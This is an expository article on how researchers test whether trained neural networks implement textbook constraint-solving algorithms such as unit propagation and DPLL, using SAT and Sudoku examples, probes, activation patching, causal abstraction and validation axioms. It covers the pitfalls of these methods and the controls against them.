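# Checking trained networks against known constraint-solving algorithms

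## What do constraint solvers do, and how can one look inside a network?

A constraint satisfaction problem consists of a set of variables, the values each variable may take, and rules on which values may occur together. In Sudoku, for example, the 81 cells are the variables, the digits 1 to 9 are the values, and the rules forbid repeating a digit in any row, column or three-by-three box. Scheduling and checking computer chips can take the same form. Computer scientists have written general programs for such problems since the early 1960s, and for the main programs they can state every step and prove what it achieves.

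Neural networks can also learn to solve these problems from examples. Training adjusts a large collection of numbers until the network's outputs are correct. The trained network contains some procedure that its makers did not design and cannot simply read from those numbers. Correct answers do not reveal the procedure, because two systems can reach the same answers in different ways. A child who has memorised the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 and a child who has learned long multiplication will agree on every product in the table, but only the second can work out 13 × 17.

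Constraint solving is a good setting for studying which procedure a trained network uses, because its textbook algorithms are exact enough to serve as hypotheses. Each algorithm specifies what a network following it would have to store, and in what order.

### One formula, worked by hand

Much of the research concerns one constraint problem, satisfiability (SAT), which is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a given logical formula true. Solvers take the formula as a list of clauses. A clause is a set of literals, at least one of which must be true, and a literal is a variable or its negation (a or ¬a). An assignment satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. *Satisfiability Solvers* (Gomes, Kautz and colleagues, 2008) surveys the standard methods. With at most two literals per clause, the problem is called 2-SAT and has fast algorithms.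 With up to three, it is NP-complete, and every known algorithm needs exponential time on the worst cases. Practical formulas are often much easier than the worst case, and solvers can handle many with over a million variables.

Take six variables and six clauses:

(a) (¬a ∨ b) (¬b ∨ c) (¬c ∨ d ∨ e) (¬c ∨ ¬d ∨ e) (¬c ∨ ¬e ∨ f)

The basic step in nearly every solver is unit propagation. If all but one of a clause's literals are false and the last is still open, that last literal must be true. The solver applies this rule until nothing more follows. In the first round, the clause (a) has only one literal, so a is true. That makes ¬a false, so in the second round (¬a ∨ b) forces b. In the third round, (¬b ∨ c) forces c. Propagation then stops because, with c true, the remaining clauses amount to (d ∨ e), (¬d ∨ e) and (¬e ∨ f), and each still has two open literals.

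The formula settles more than this. If d is false, (d ∨ e) requires e to be true, and if d is true, (¬d ∨ e) requires the same. So e is true in every solution, and so is f. *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators* (Yang, Lee and Park, 2022) would say that the clauses entail e, meaning that every assignment that satisfies them makes e true. Unit propagation is sound deduction, meaning that it never removes a value some solution needs. It is not complete, because it does not always remove every value that no solution needs.

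To get further, a solver can guess. The DPLL procedure, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, alternates guesses with unit propagation. Suppose it guesses that e is false. Then (d ∨ e) forces d to be true and (¬d ∨ e) forces d to be false, which is a conflict. DPLL undoes the guess and everything that followed from it, then sets e to true. Propagation now makes f true. Either value of d works, so 2 of the 64 possible assignments satisfy the formula.

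CDCL, conflict-driven clause learning, starts out the same way and runs into the same conflict, but it also works out a reason. Its tool is resolution: if one clause contains x and another contains ¬x, then the clause made of all their other literals must hold too. Resolving (¬c ∨ d ∨ e) with (¬c ∨ ¬d ∨ e) removes d and leaves

¬c ∨ e.

The solver adds this clause to the formula and withdraws the guess. Since c is true, the new clause forces e by unit propagation, and f follows. The learned clause forces a literal at once because of how it is built. Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik (2008), in *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers*, explain that the analysis keeps resolving until the clause holds a single literal from the latest guess and its consequences. All its other literals were already false before that guess, so when the solver withdraws the guess, only that one literal is unassigned.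 Learning doesn't change the set of solutions, because each new clause follows from the old ones.

The extra work saves nothing on six variables. In a larger formula, though, c might depend on an earlier guess. The solver could then drop c, return to it much later and infer e immediately, whereas DPLL would have to try ¬e and fail again. Gomes and colleagues report that, for some unsatisfiable formulas, clause learning allows exponentially shorter proofs than plain DPLL. Both procedures are complete, meaning that they end with either a satisfying assignment or a proof that none exists.

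### Sudoku as a set of clauses

Sudoku translates directly into a SAT problem. Lynce and Ouaknine, in *Sudoku as a SAT Problem*, use 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 true-or-false variables, one for each statement such as "row 4, column 8 holds a 3". Each clue in the starting grid becomes a clause with one literal. Their minimal encoding adds two other kinds of clause. For each cell, a clause of nine literals requires at least one digit. For each digit and each pair of cells in the same row, column or box, a clause of two literals forbids the digit from appearing in both cells.

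Human solvers begin with the naked single, a cell with only one possible digit left. In the encoding, once a digit is on the grid, two-literal clauses rule it out elsewhere in its row, column and box. Each cell also has a nine-literal clause that requires it to have a digit. The literals in this clause that are not yet false form the cell's candidate set, the digits still possible there. When eight are false, unit propagation on the clause forces the ninth, which is the same step as filling in a naked single.

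The other beginner's technique, the hidden single, finds a digit with only one place left in a row, column or box, even if that cell has several candidates. This is also unit propagation, but on a clause such as "the digit 3 has a place in row 4". The minimal encoding has no such clauses, although its rules imply them. Lynce and Ouaknine add them in an extended encoding, along with clauses that forbid two digits in one cell. This raises the total from 8,829 clauses to 11,988, before counting the clues.

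The added clauses, even if redundant, greatly increase what unit propagation can solve. On 24,260 hard puzzles with 17 clues each, it solved none under the minimal encoding and 47 per cent under the extended one. The hypothesis that a network does unit propagation is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the clauses. It could describe a network that finds only naked singles or one that also finds hidden singles, and the second would get much further in solving puzzles.

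With the failed literal rule added, the extended encoding also solved the remaining 53 per cent of puzzles. The rule assumes a literal is true, propagates, and sets it to false if a conflict appears, as happened with ¬e in the worked formula. *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle* (Norvig, 2006) uses the more familiar combination of constraint propagation and search, with about a page of code for the main idea.

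### Other ways to the same answer

The crudest alternative to deduction is enumeration, which checks every possible assignment against the clauses. The worked formula has only 2⁶ = 64 assignments, but a formula with forty variables has about a trillion. Enumeration draws no partial conclusions, so it never marks b as "forced" before c. It is a serious candidate for what a network trained only on tiny problems does, though it would be hopeless as a general method.

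Aspvall, Plass and Tarjan (1979), in *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Testing the Truth of Certain Quantified Boolean Formulas*, solve 2-SAT with a graph. A clause (u ∨ v) is equivalent to two implications, "if not u then v" and "if not v then u", and the graph has one point for every literal and one arrow for every implication. They prove that the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when some variable and its negation lie in the same strong component, a group of points in which every point can be reached from every other by following arrows. To find a solution, their algorithm starts from the components at the ends of the chains of arrows and works backwards, marking each unmarked component true and the component of opposite literals false. In the worked formula, once c is true, the rest is a 2-SAT problem whose arrows include those from ¬e to d, from d to e and from e to f. The algorithm marks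 f true, then e, then picks a value for d. It never has to undo a choice, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of variables and clauses.

Local search instead starts with a complete assignment that is probably wrong. Walksat, one of the best-known programs of this type, picks a violated clause at random and flips one of its variables. It prefers a flip that breaks no other clause. If there is none, it flips a random variable in the clause with some fixed probability, and otherwise flips the one that breaks the fewest clauses. Suppose that all six variables in the worked formula start out false, so that only (a) is violated. Flipping a repairs it and breaks (¬a ∨ b). Flipping b repairs that and breaks (¬b ∨ c). A lucky run then flips c, e and f and finishes in five flips, in nearly the order of unit propagation. But after the first flip, undoing the previous flip breaks no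 more clauses than continuing does, until f is the only flip that breaks nothing, so a typical run goes back and forth. Local search can find a solution but can't prove that none exists.

Belief propagation estimates, for each variable, the share of satisfying assignments in which the variable is true. In the worked formula, that share is 1 for e and one half for d. The algorithm computes its estimates by passing messages back and forth between clauses and variables. A message from a clause to a variable reflects how likely the clause's other literals are to all be false, in which case this variable has to satisfy the clause. If every message is a certainty, the method comes very close to unit propagation. The estimates can be wrong where chains of clauses loop back on themselves. A descendant called survey propagation fixes the variables with the most extreme estimates, simplifies the formula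 and repeats. According to Gomes and colleagues, it solved random formulas with a million variables with almost no backtracking, but its success did not carry over to structured, real-world problems.

Semidefinite relaxation replaces each true-or-false variable with an arrow of length one in a space of several dimensions. An arrow that points the same way as a reference arrow stands for true, one that points the opposite way stands for false, and the directions in between have no logical meaning. The solver turns the arrows to reduce a smooth penalty for violated clauses, then rounds each arrow to true or false. The rounded result may still violate a clause, and the computation contains no chain of deductions to find. The method comes from MAXSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible, where, as Yang and colleagues note, it has better approximation guarantees than the usual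 linear relaxation. They also name SATNet, a neural network that builds on it.

### What is inside a network

A running network computes only numbers, called activations. Training sets other numbers, the weights, which determine how each batch of activations produces the next. The network's design determines how the batches connect, and three designs matter for constraint solving.

The transformer is the design behind today's language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which may be pieces of words or, for a logic problem, symbols such as a literal or a bracket. Each token starts as a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and a stack of layers updates these vectors. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the sequence, and then a small feed-forward network (an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately.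 Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is there:

x ← x + attention(x), then x ← x + MLP(x)

Leaving out some rescaling, each layer adds its output to the vector at each position, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Earlier layers pass results to later ones through it, so it is the natural place to look for intermediate conclusions. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at the current position into probabilities for the next token.

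Attention consists of several parallel heads. From the vector at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The weight that position i gives to position j grows with the match between the query at i and the key at j, and the head adds the weighted mixture of values to the stream at i. In the worked formula, a head might copy "b is true" to the position of (¬b ∨ c), and an MLP might then turn it into "c is true". The design doesn't guarantee that training produces this. Because the number of layers is fixed, the model can perform only a limited number of dependent steps before it produces the next token. To follow a long chain of forced literals, it needs either a shortcut or intermediate results that it writes out as text. This is one reason to train transformers on solver traces, the written records of a solver's steps.

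Message-passing graph networks take the problem as a graph instead of a sequence. Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained one such network, NeuroSAT, to predict whether formulas are satisfiable (*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*). It has a node for every literal and a node for every clause, each with its own vector of 128 numbers. In each iteration, every clause collects messages from its literals and updates its vector. Then every literal collects messages from its clauses and its negation, and updates its vector. At the end, each literal produces one number, and the average over all literals gives the prediction. The order of the clauses doesn't affect the result, and the same weights work for a formula of any size. The architecture rules out very few of the candidate algorithms, because it suits unit propagation and belief propagation equally well, and local search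 also needs little more than an exchange between clauses and their literals.

A recurrent network repeatedly applies one learned update to its own state. NeuroSAT is recurrent because every iteration uses the same weights. Selsam and colleagues trained it with 26 iterations per problem and could then run it for hundreds or thousands more. A standard transformer has separate weights in every layer, so it can't be extended this way. Recurrent networks resemble textbook solvers, which also repeat one rule until nothing changes, but what the learned update does in each pass is still an open question for any given network.

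### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. To test for unit propagation, researchers might run a network on thousands of formulas, record the residual stream after some layer, and train a probe to predict whether propagation has forced c by that point. The probe is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. If the probe does well on formulas it was not trained on, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to read.

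A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the information. The probe may also be picking up something that merely correlates with the target. For example, if c is usually true in formulas where it often appears without a negation, the probe can predict c's value from a count of those appearances. And because the input contains the whole formula, a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the answer by itself. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple and by training the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained network for comparison. If a probe fails, the quantity may be absent, or the network may store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

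In an intervention, the researcher changes a network's activations and records the effect on the output. In activation patching, the new values come from a run on a different input. Suppose a network outputs whether c must be true, and its answer for the worked formula is yes. Changing the clause (¬a ∨ b) to (¬a ∨ ¬b) forces b to be false, so (¬b ∨ c) holds whether or not c is true, and the right answer becomes no. The researcher runs the network on both formulas and copies the activations that seem to encode b from the run on the changed formula into the run on the original. If the network derives c from b, its answer should switch from yes to no. In a network that checks all 64 assignments, the answer about c need not depend on any stored value for b.

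Patching comes closer than probing to showing what the output depends on, but it can also mislead. The patched activations may carry information besides the value of b, and that information may be what changes the answer. If the answer doesn't change, the network may hold a second copy of the value elsewhere. Ablation, which removes a component or replaces its output with an average, is even less precise. If accuracy collapses without a certain attention head, the network needed that head, but the result doesn't show what the head computed. Accuracy may even collapse because the removal pushes later layers into a range of activations that never occurred in training. A convincing result also has to hold over many inputs and at every step of the proposed algorithm, which requires a formal definition of a match.

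## What counts as a match between a network and an algorithm?

A network can match an algorithm in several ways, some much easier to achieve than others. The weakest match is giving the same answers, because a network that is always right on 2-SAT matches DPLL, the implication graph method and enumeration equally well.

Errors are more informative than correct answers, because procedures that both succeed on some inputs may fail on different ones. A network that had learned only unit propagation should miss e in the worked formula, and should miss the same literals as unit propagation in other formulas. But different procedures can make the same errors, and this comparison can't be used on a network that makes none.

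In a closer match, the network also represents the algorithm's intermediate states. At some point inside the network, the activations should encode that a and b are true while c is still undecided. The match is closer still if the network computes each state from the previous one by the algorithm's rule. A network could represent all the right states but compute each one separately from the input.

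The most demanding comparison is how the network and the algorithm respond to interventions. Changing the value of b stored in the network should have the same effect as changing b in the algorithm. This tests whether the network uses what it stores, which observation alone cannot show. The other comparisons are still useful because intervention experiments often measure only the final answer.

### Four axioms

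*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) turns these ideas into four measurable conditions. The conditions are inspired by abstract interpretation, a way of analysing computer programs by tracking a simplified version of the data.

Suppose we divide the network t into n successive parts, such as its layers, and the hypothesised algorithm into n steps h₁, …, hₙ. Let Tᵢ(x) be the network's activations after part i on input x, and let Rᵢ be the rest of the network, so that t(x) = Rᵢ(Tᵢ(x)). Let Hᵢ(x) be the state of the algorithm after step i.

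Activations are lists of real numbers and the algorithm works on symbols, so comparing them requires translation in both directions. The abstraction map αᵢ turns the activations after part i into values of the algorithm's variables, much as a probe does. The concretisation map γᵢ turns a symbolic state into activations that the rest of the network can process. The researcher must supply both maps for every part. For an input x drawn at random from a stated distribution, the following must hold for every i.

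Prefix equivalence:

Pr[ αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(x) ] ≥ 1 − ε

Component equivalence:

Pr[ αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))) ] ≥ 1 − ε

Prefix replaceability:

Pr[ t(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(x))) ] ≥ 1 − ε

Component replaceability:

Pr[ t(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))))) ] ≥ 1 − ε

Suppose a network has three parts and outputs whether c must be true. The hypothesis is that each part performs one round of unit propagation, and the last part then outputs the answer for c. On the worked formula, the algorithm's state is {a} after the first round and {a, b} after the second, and it outputs yes after the third.

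Prefix equivalence compares the network's state with the state that the algorithm would have reached on its own, so α₂ must give {a, b} after the second part. Component equivalence compares each part's output with what the algorithm would produce from the input that part actually received. Suppose the network runs one round late, so that α₁ gives the empty set and α₂ gives {a}. Prefix equivalence fails after both parts. Component equivalence fails for the first part but holds for the second, because one round of propagation from the empty set produces {a}.

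To test prefix replaceability, the researcher runs the algorithm to compute {a, b}, converts this into activations with γ₂, and substitutes them for the network's own. The network's third part then runs as usual and should give the same answer about c as before. The test for component replaceability is the same, except that the algorithm performs only the second step, starting from whatever α₁ extracts from the network.

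Replaceability tests whether the network relies on information missing from the symbolic state, which probes do not test. The inserted activations contain only what γ₂ can build from the symbolic state, so if the third part relied on anything else in the original activations, the answer will change on some inputs. The researcher compares the new answers with the network's original answers rather than the correct ones, so a good hypothesis has to reproduce the network's mistakes, and the test inputs need no labels. The share of inputs on which the answers disagree estimates the match error ε.

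Palumbo and colleagues regard the four axioms as a minimum, necessary in their view but perhaps not sufficient.

### How small errors add up

Checking each part separately is not enough, because errors can add up along the chain. The network's state after part i + 1 can differ from the algorithm's either because it already differed after part i or because part i + 1 introduces a new error. If each part has a match error of at most ε, the union bound guarantees only that the error of a chain of k parts is at most kε. For three parts with a match error of 0.05 each, the bound is 0.15. If the errors were independent, the figure would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.14. For twenty such parts, the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the error.

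That argument covers the two equivalence axioms. For replaceability, Palumbo and colleagues could derive a bound only by assuming that each γᵢ exactly inverts αᵢ and that every part of the network is invertible, which is rarely true of ordinary networks.

They also demonstrated the problem by deliberately adding errors to a hypothesis. Their interpretation of a transformer trained on 2-SAT begins by parsing the formula into ten clauses. They replaced each parsed clause with a random one 1 per cent of the time, so that nearly one formula in ten contained an error. The component scores for the later parts did not change, because those tests start from the network's real activations and don't use the parsed clauses. Prefix equivalence at the final answer worsened from an ε of 0.013 to 0.032.

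The errors changed the answer much less often than one time in ten, because one wrong clause often leaves satisfiability unchanged. Adding up component errors can therefore also greatly overestimate the total error. The only way to learn how the errors combine is to measure the prefixes.

### Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing

Two other formal approaches rely mainly on interventions. Causal abstraction treats the network and the algorithm as two systems of causes and effects, and tests whether corresponding changes have corresponding results. The test uses interchange interventions, in which the researcher patches the activations for one variable from one run into another, as in the earlier example with b, and makes the same swap in the algorithm to predict the network's output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two outputs agree.

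A variable in the algorithm seldom has its own set of neurons in the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, distributed alignment search. This method uses an invertible function φ, the alignment map, to rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates, with a separate block of coordinates for each variable. The researcher swaps a block and applies φ⁻¹ to return to ordinary activations. Training adjusts φ until the network's outputs after such swaps agree with the algorithm's. The researcher then computes the final score on fresh inputs.

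Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about a network by making changes that should not affect its output if the hypothesis is right. Suppose the hypothesis is that a group of activations matters only because it encodes whether propagation has forced b. The researcher replaces those activations with ones from a randomly chosen formula in which b has the same status, forced or not forced.

Palumbo and colleagues object that causal abstraction and causal scrubbing mainly compare final outputs, so neither directly checks that the intermediate steps correspond. Causal abstraction maps activations to symbols but not symbols to activations, and causal scrubbing has only something like the reverse map. In an example they take from Scheurer and colleagues, a network stores 1/x at some point in its computation, and the hypothesis is that it stores x. Any two inputs with the same x also have the same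 1/x, so scrubbing never changes the output and the false hypothesis passes, as it does under interchange interventions.

The axioms catch this mistake only if the maps are limited. No linear map turns 1/x into x at more than two values of x, so with linear maps prefix equivalence fails. With unrestricted maps, α can do the division, and Palumbo and colleagues concede that their axioms then pass the false hypothesis too. An unrestricted map, like an overly powerful probe, could also do the propagation itself. That would be a more serious problem than confusing x with 1/x, which is arguably harmless because the two carry the same information.

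According to Palumbo and colleagues, Geiger and colleagues suggest supplying causal abstraction's missing map by inverting the abstraction map. But many different activations usually correspond to one symbolic state, so the inverse gives a set of activations, and evaluating the network on sets may not be feasible. Interchange interventions have a practical advantage because they copy values from a real run, whereas γ may construct activations that the network never produces. Palumbo and colleagues describe the approaches as complementary. Using both kinds of test makes a false match less likely to go undetected than using either alone.

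### A flexible map can match anything

The main objection to all these methods is that the researcher may create the match. Sutter and colleagues proved that if nothing limits the alignment map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, under the kind of intervention researchers normally use. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that each layer preserves all information about the input, that suitable activations at any layer can produce any output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

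If a layer preserves the whole input, φ can recover the input and compute any variable the algorithm uses. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can produce whatever activations make the remaining layers give the required answer. The map itself then computes the algorithm, so the match would be perfect for unit propagation, enumeration or any other algorithm.

This proves that such a map exists, but not that anyone would find it. The map may need complete knowledge of the network, and Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting. They therefore ran experiments with maps that a computer can learn.

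In one task, a small network received four vectors and had to determine whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" had the same truth value. A natural algorithm computes the two comparisons and then compares the results. With linear maps, this algorithm matched the network well in the early layers and much less well in the third. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent evidence about where the network stores the comparisons disappeared. The most complex maps achieved over 80 per cent interchange accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights.

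Sutter and colleagues got an even starker result with Pythia, a family of openly available language models, which they tested in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a text that introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records which name occurs again. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. They also matched it to fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which can't do the task.

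Some attempts failed. For an algorithm that copies the first vector and computes the rest in one step, accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every type of map, probably because the maps were still too weak. More usefully, a map trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with other names, a problem that ordinary held-out data had not exposed.

Linear maps are the usual safeguard. In the largest Pythia model, their accuracy rose as the model learned the task, whereas a sufficiently complex non-linear map matched almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. The accuracy of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's own, so they too may learn part of the task.

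Requiring linearity can also exclude real mechanisms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reviews the dispute and cites small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear form. It also reports that, as of August 2025, nobody had found a pretrained language model that stores a causal variable in a non-linear form. A failed linear test is therefore weaker evidence against an algorithm in a small, specially trained recurrent network than in a language model.

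### Several algorithms in one network

More than one algorithm can fit a network even when the map between them is limited. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

The first search found 85 circuits, parts of the network that still give every correct answer when everything else is removed. On average, each circuit had 536 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms matched with perfect interchange accuracy, in a total of 159 different ways.

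As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network in the experiment had exactly one interpretation.

XOR is an extreme case, since with only two true-or-false inputs an algorithm has very few chances to be wrong. A solver's record on thousands of formulas is a much stricter test. The experiments partly support this, because networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, although the decline levelled off after four gates. But the problem also appeared in a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that performed perfectly.

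Whether it matters that several incompatible explanations fit the same network depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that lets them do it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Incompatible explanations are a more serious problem for someone who wants to know which algorithm a network learned. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. They suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and give causal reasons for leaving out any component.

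### The clock and the pizza

The best-known dispute over rival algorithms concerns modular addition, or addition on a clock face, where 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Many of these networks placed the numbers around a circle, with each number a at the angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/59.

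An earlier analysis by Nanda and colleagues had concluded that such a network adds the two angles, as a clock does. Each candidate answer c then receives the score

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct sum. Zhong and colleagues proposed that some networks instead average the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The network therefore only has to find the slice of the pizza that contains the midpoint. The score becomes

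|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the slices meet. For example, on an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, even though their sums are 8 and 10.

Both types of network answered every question correctly because they used several circles with different values of w, which compensated for one another's errors. The networks behaved differently when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle. Accuracy fell to zero for certain values of a − b in a network with constant attention, as the pizza account predicts, but did not depend on a − b in a network with ordinary attention. They also fitted both formulas to the scores of the constant-attention network. The pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance. The clock formula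 explained 75 per cent, which might well have seemed encouraging if it had been the only formula tested.

Two later papers dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) accept that the detailed circuits may vary, but argue that groups of neurons each narrow the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network combines these sets until one candidate stands out. On their account, the clock and the pizza are two ways of doing this, just as breadth-first search is one algorithm whether the program keeps its list of nodes in a queue or another structure.

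In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined groups of neurons in the first layer after attention in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points formed the filled disc described in the pizza account. The activations in the clock network also depended on a − b. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed almost the same pattern with either type of attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

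This is partly a factual disagreement about what the clock networks do, and the later evidence on that is stronger because it includes the original networks and a much larger sample of new ones. The rest of the disagreement is about how much detail an algorithm includes. Zhong and colleagues measured the final scores and how they respond to small changes in the inputs, whereas the later work looked at the geometry of a hidden layer. Constraint solving raises the same issue, so a researcher has to choose the level of detail before testing. "The network does unit propagation" might mean that it ends with the right forced literals, that it adds them in the right rounds, or that it derives each one from the same clause as the textbook procedure.

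Some evidence doesn't distinguish between the candidate algorithms. Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, trained transformers in which most weights could only be +1 or −1. The familiar periodic patterns appeared, but Li acknowledges that these patterns don't establish which algorithm the networks had learned.

### What counts as equal

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to Nanda and colleagues' account of a network that adds modulo 113. The intermediate values in that algorithm are sines and cosines. Two real numbers from different computations are almost never exactly equal, so a researcher applying the axioms has to decide which differences to ignore.

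For the middle step of the algorithm, Palumbo and colleagues first counted two states as equal if the difference between them had no effect on the later output of either the network or the algorithm. They found no disagreements under this definition, and ε was 0.000335 rather than zero only because it is the upper end of a confidence interval. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, ε was 1 for both prefix and component equivalence, so the network and the algorithm essentially never agreed.

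Both figures are correct for the same network. The low one means that the differences do not affect the answer, and the high one means that the network does not store the algorithm's values even to one decimal place. The more generous rule is also somewhat circular, because it uses the output to decide when two internal states are the same, while the equivalence axioms are supposed to test those states independently of the output. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off.

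Constraint solvers are easier in this respect, because a literal is true, false or open, so the algorithm's values need no rounding. Researchers still have to decide how active a neuron must be to count as "true", and we should be equally suspicious of a result that depends heavily on that threshold.

### Controls

As a precaution, the researcher can fix the type of map in advance and report how the match changes as the map becomes more complex. If an algorithm fits only with a deep non-linear map, the map, rather than the network, may well be solving the formula. As with probes, an untrained network gives a baseline. A match of 85 per cent means little if the untrained network reaches 80. The test inputs should also differ in a relevant way from those used to train the map, as the new names did in the language experiment. For a solver, they might be formulas with longer chains of forced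 literals.

Rival algorithms need to be tested with equally flexible maps and equally careful tuning. The test set also needs inputs on which the algorithms behave differently. If unit propagation can solve every formula in the set, it will reach the same conclusions as enumeration, so the conclusions can't show which of the two the network matches.

The most direct way to test a method is to try it on a network whose algorithm is already known. Tracr makes such networks by compiling programs written in a small language called RASP into transformer weights. A sound method should accept the algorithm that was compiled and reject plausible alternatives. Palumbo and colleagues mention such compilers when discussing two further axioms, which they leave for future work. The stronger axiom requires that compiling the hypothesised algorithm reproduce the network exactly, including its weights, while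 the weaker requires only the same architecture and number of parameters.

Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may still fail on trained networks. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained so that their internals follow known algorithms. These transformers resemble the networks researchers want to understand somewhat more closely than compiled networks do.

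## How does a textbook procedure become a testable hypothesis?

Before comparing a network with a textbook procedure, a researcher has to work out what information the activations would contain if the network ran that procedure, in what order the information would appear, and on which inputs the procedure would fail. Unit propagation is a good place to start because it yields the most detailed predictions.

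### Rounds, layers and order

Bailleux (2011), in *On the expressive power of unit resolution*, numbers the rounds of unit propagation and collects the literals that each one produces. A derived literal l therefore has an exact round number:

r(l) = 1 + min over clauses C containing l of [ max over the other literals m in C of r(¬m) ]

In words, a clause forces l one round after the last of its other literals becomes false, and if several clauses force l, the earliest sets its round. A clause with a single literal has no others, so its literal gets round 1. In the worked formula from the first section, a, b and c have rounds 1, 2 and 3, while e and f have none. With n variables, n + 1 rounds are always enough.

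One round of unit propagation fits the arithmetic of a network layer quite well. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) writes it with vectors that have one entry per literal. One vector marks the literals in a clause, another marks the literals that are not yet false, and their dot product counts the literals in the clause that could still be true. Adding the vectors of all clauses whose count is exactly 1, then subtracting the literals that already have a value, leaves only the new deductions. For example, once b is true, the count for (¬b ∨ c) is 1 and the new literal is c.

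If a layer performs at most one round, a literal with round k should not be readable before layer k. The predicted layer number could easily be wrong, because a layer might perform two rounds, or training might produce a shortcut for a common pair of clauses. It is safer to predict only the order, with b becoming readable no later than c. A better test changes a literal's round without changing its truth value. In the worked formula, c is already true in every solution, but adding the clause (b) moves it from round 3 to round 2, so it should become readable earlier. There would be no reason to expect this shift if the network enumerated assignments, because the number of assignments to check stays the same.

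Long chains of removals also test the hypothesis. If there are n variables with d values each, and each constraint involves two variables, propagation can remove at most nd values. Earlier researchers had found problems in which a number of removals proportional to nd must happen one after another, even if the solver works in parallel. *The Propagation Depth of Local Consistency* (Berkholz, 2014) extended this result to stronger forms of propagation, which rule out combinations of k − 1 values instead of single values. The number of unavoidable successive steps then grows as nᵏ⁻¹dᵏ⁻¹, which is also the most steps such a procedure can take.

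A 12-layer transformer that performs one round per layer should miss every literal that the procedure first derives in round 13 or later. If it performs two rounds per layer, it should reach round 24. A sharp drop in accuracy at the predicted limit would be strong evidence for the hypothesis, particularly if the limit moved in a deeper network. A gradual decline with chain length would fit almost any procedure, because longer chains are generally harder. A shallow network that is reliable on very long chains must be doing something other than one round per layer.

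The final state, unlike the rounds, doesn't depend on the order in which a solver visits the clauses. Apt proves this in *The Role of Commutativity in Constraint Propagation Algorithms* for any finite set of rules that never retract anything and are monotonic, meaning that a rule given more information never concludes less, as long as the number of possible states is finite. Suppose one order of steps ends in state s, and let t be any state in which no rule has anything to add. The starting state contains nothing that t lacks. If the current state contains nothing that t lacks, the next step can't add anything that t lacks either, because the same rule applied to t adds nothing. So t contains s. If t is the end state of another order, the same argument shows that s contains t, so they are equal.

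Researchers can shuffle the clauses and check whether the network ends up with the same literals. This check is useful for a transformer, which reads clauses in sequence, but not for a message-passing graph network, which would pass regardless of what it computes because its design ignores clause order.

### Monotonicity as a test

A researcher can also test monotonicity directly by recording what a network derives from a puzzle, adding a correct clue, and running the network again. If the network performs unit propagation, it must make every earlier deduction again, each in the same round as before or an earlier one. The added clue must agree with at least one solution, because every conclusion follows from a contradiction.

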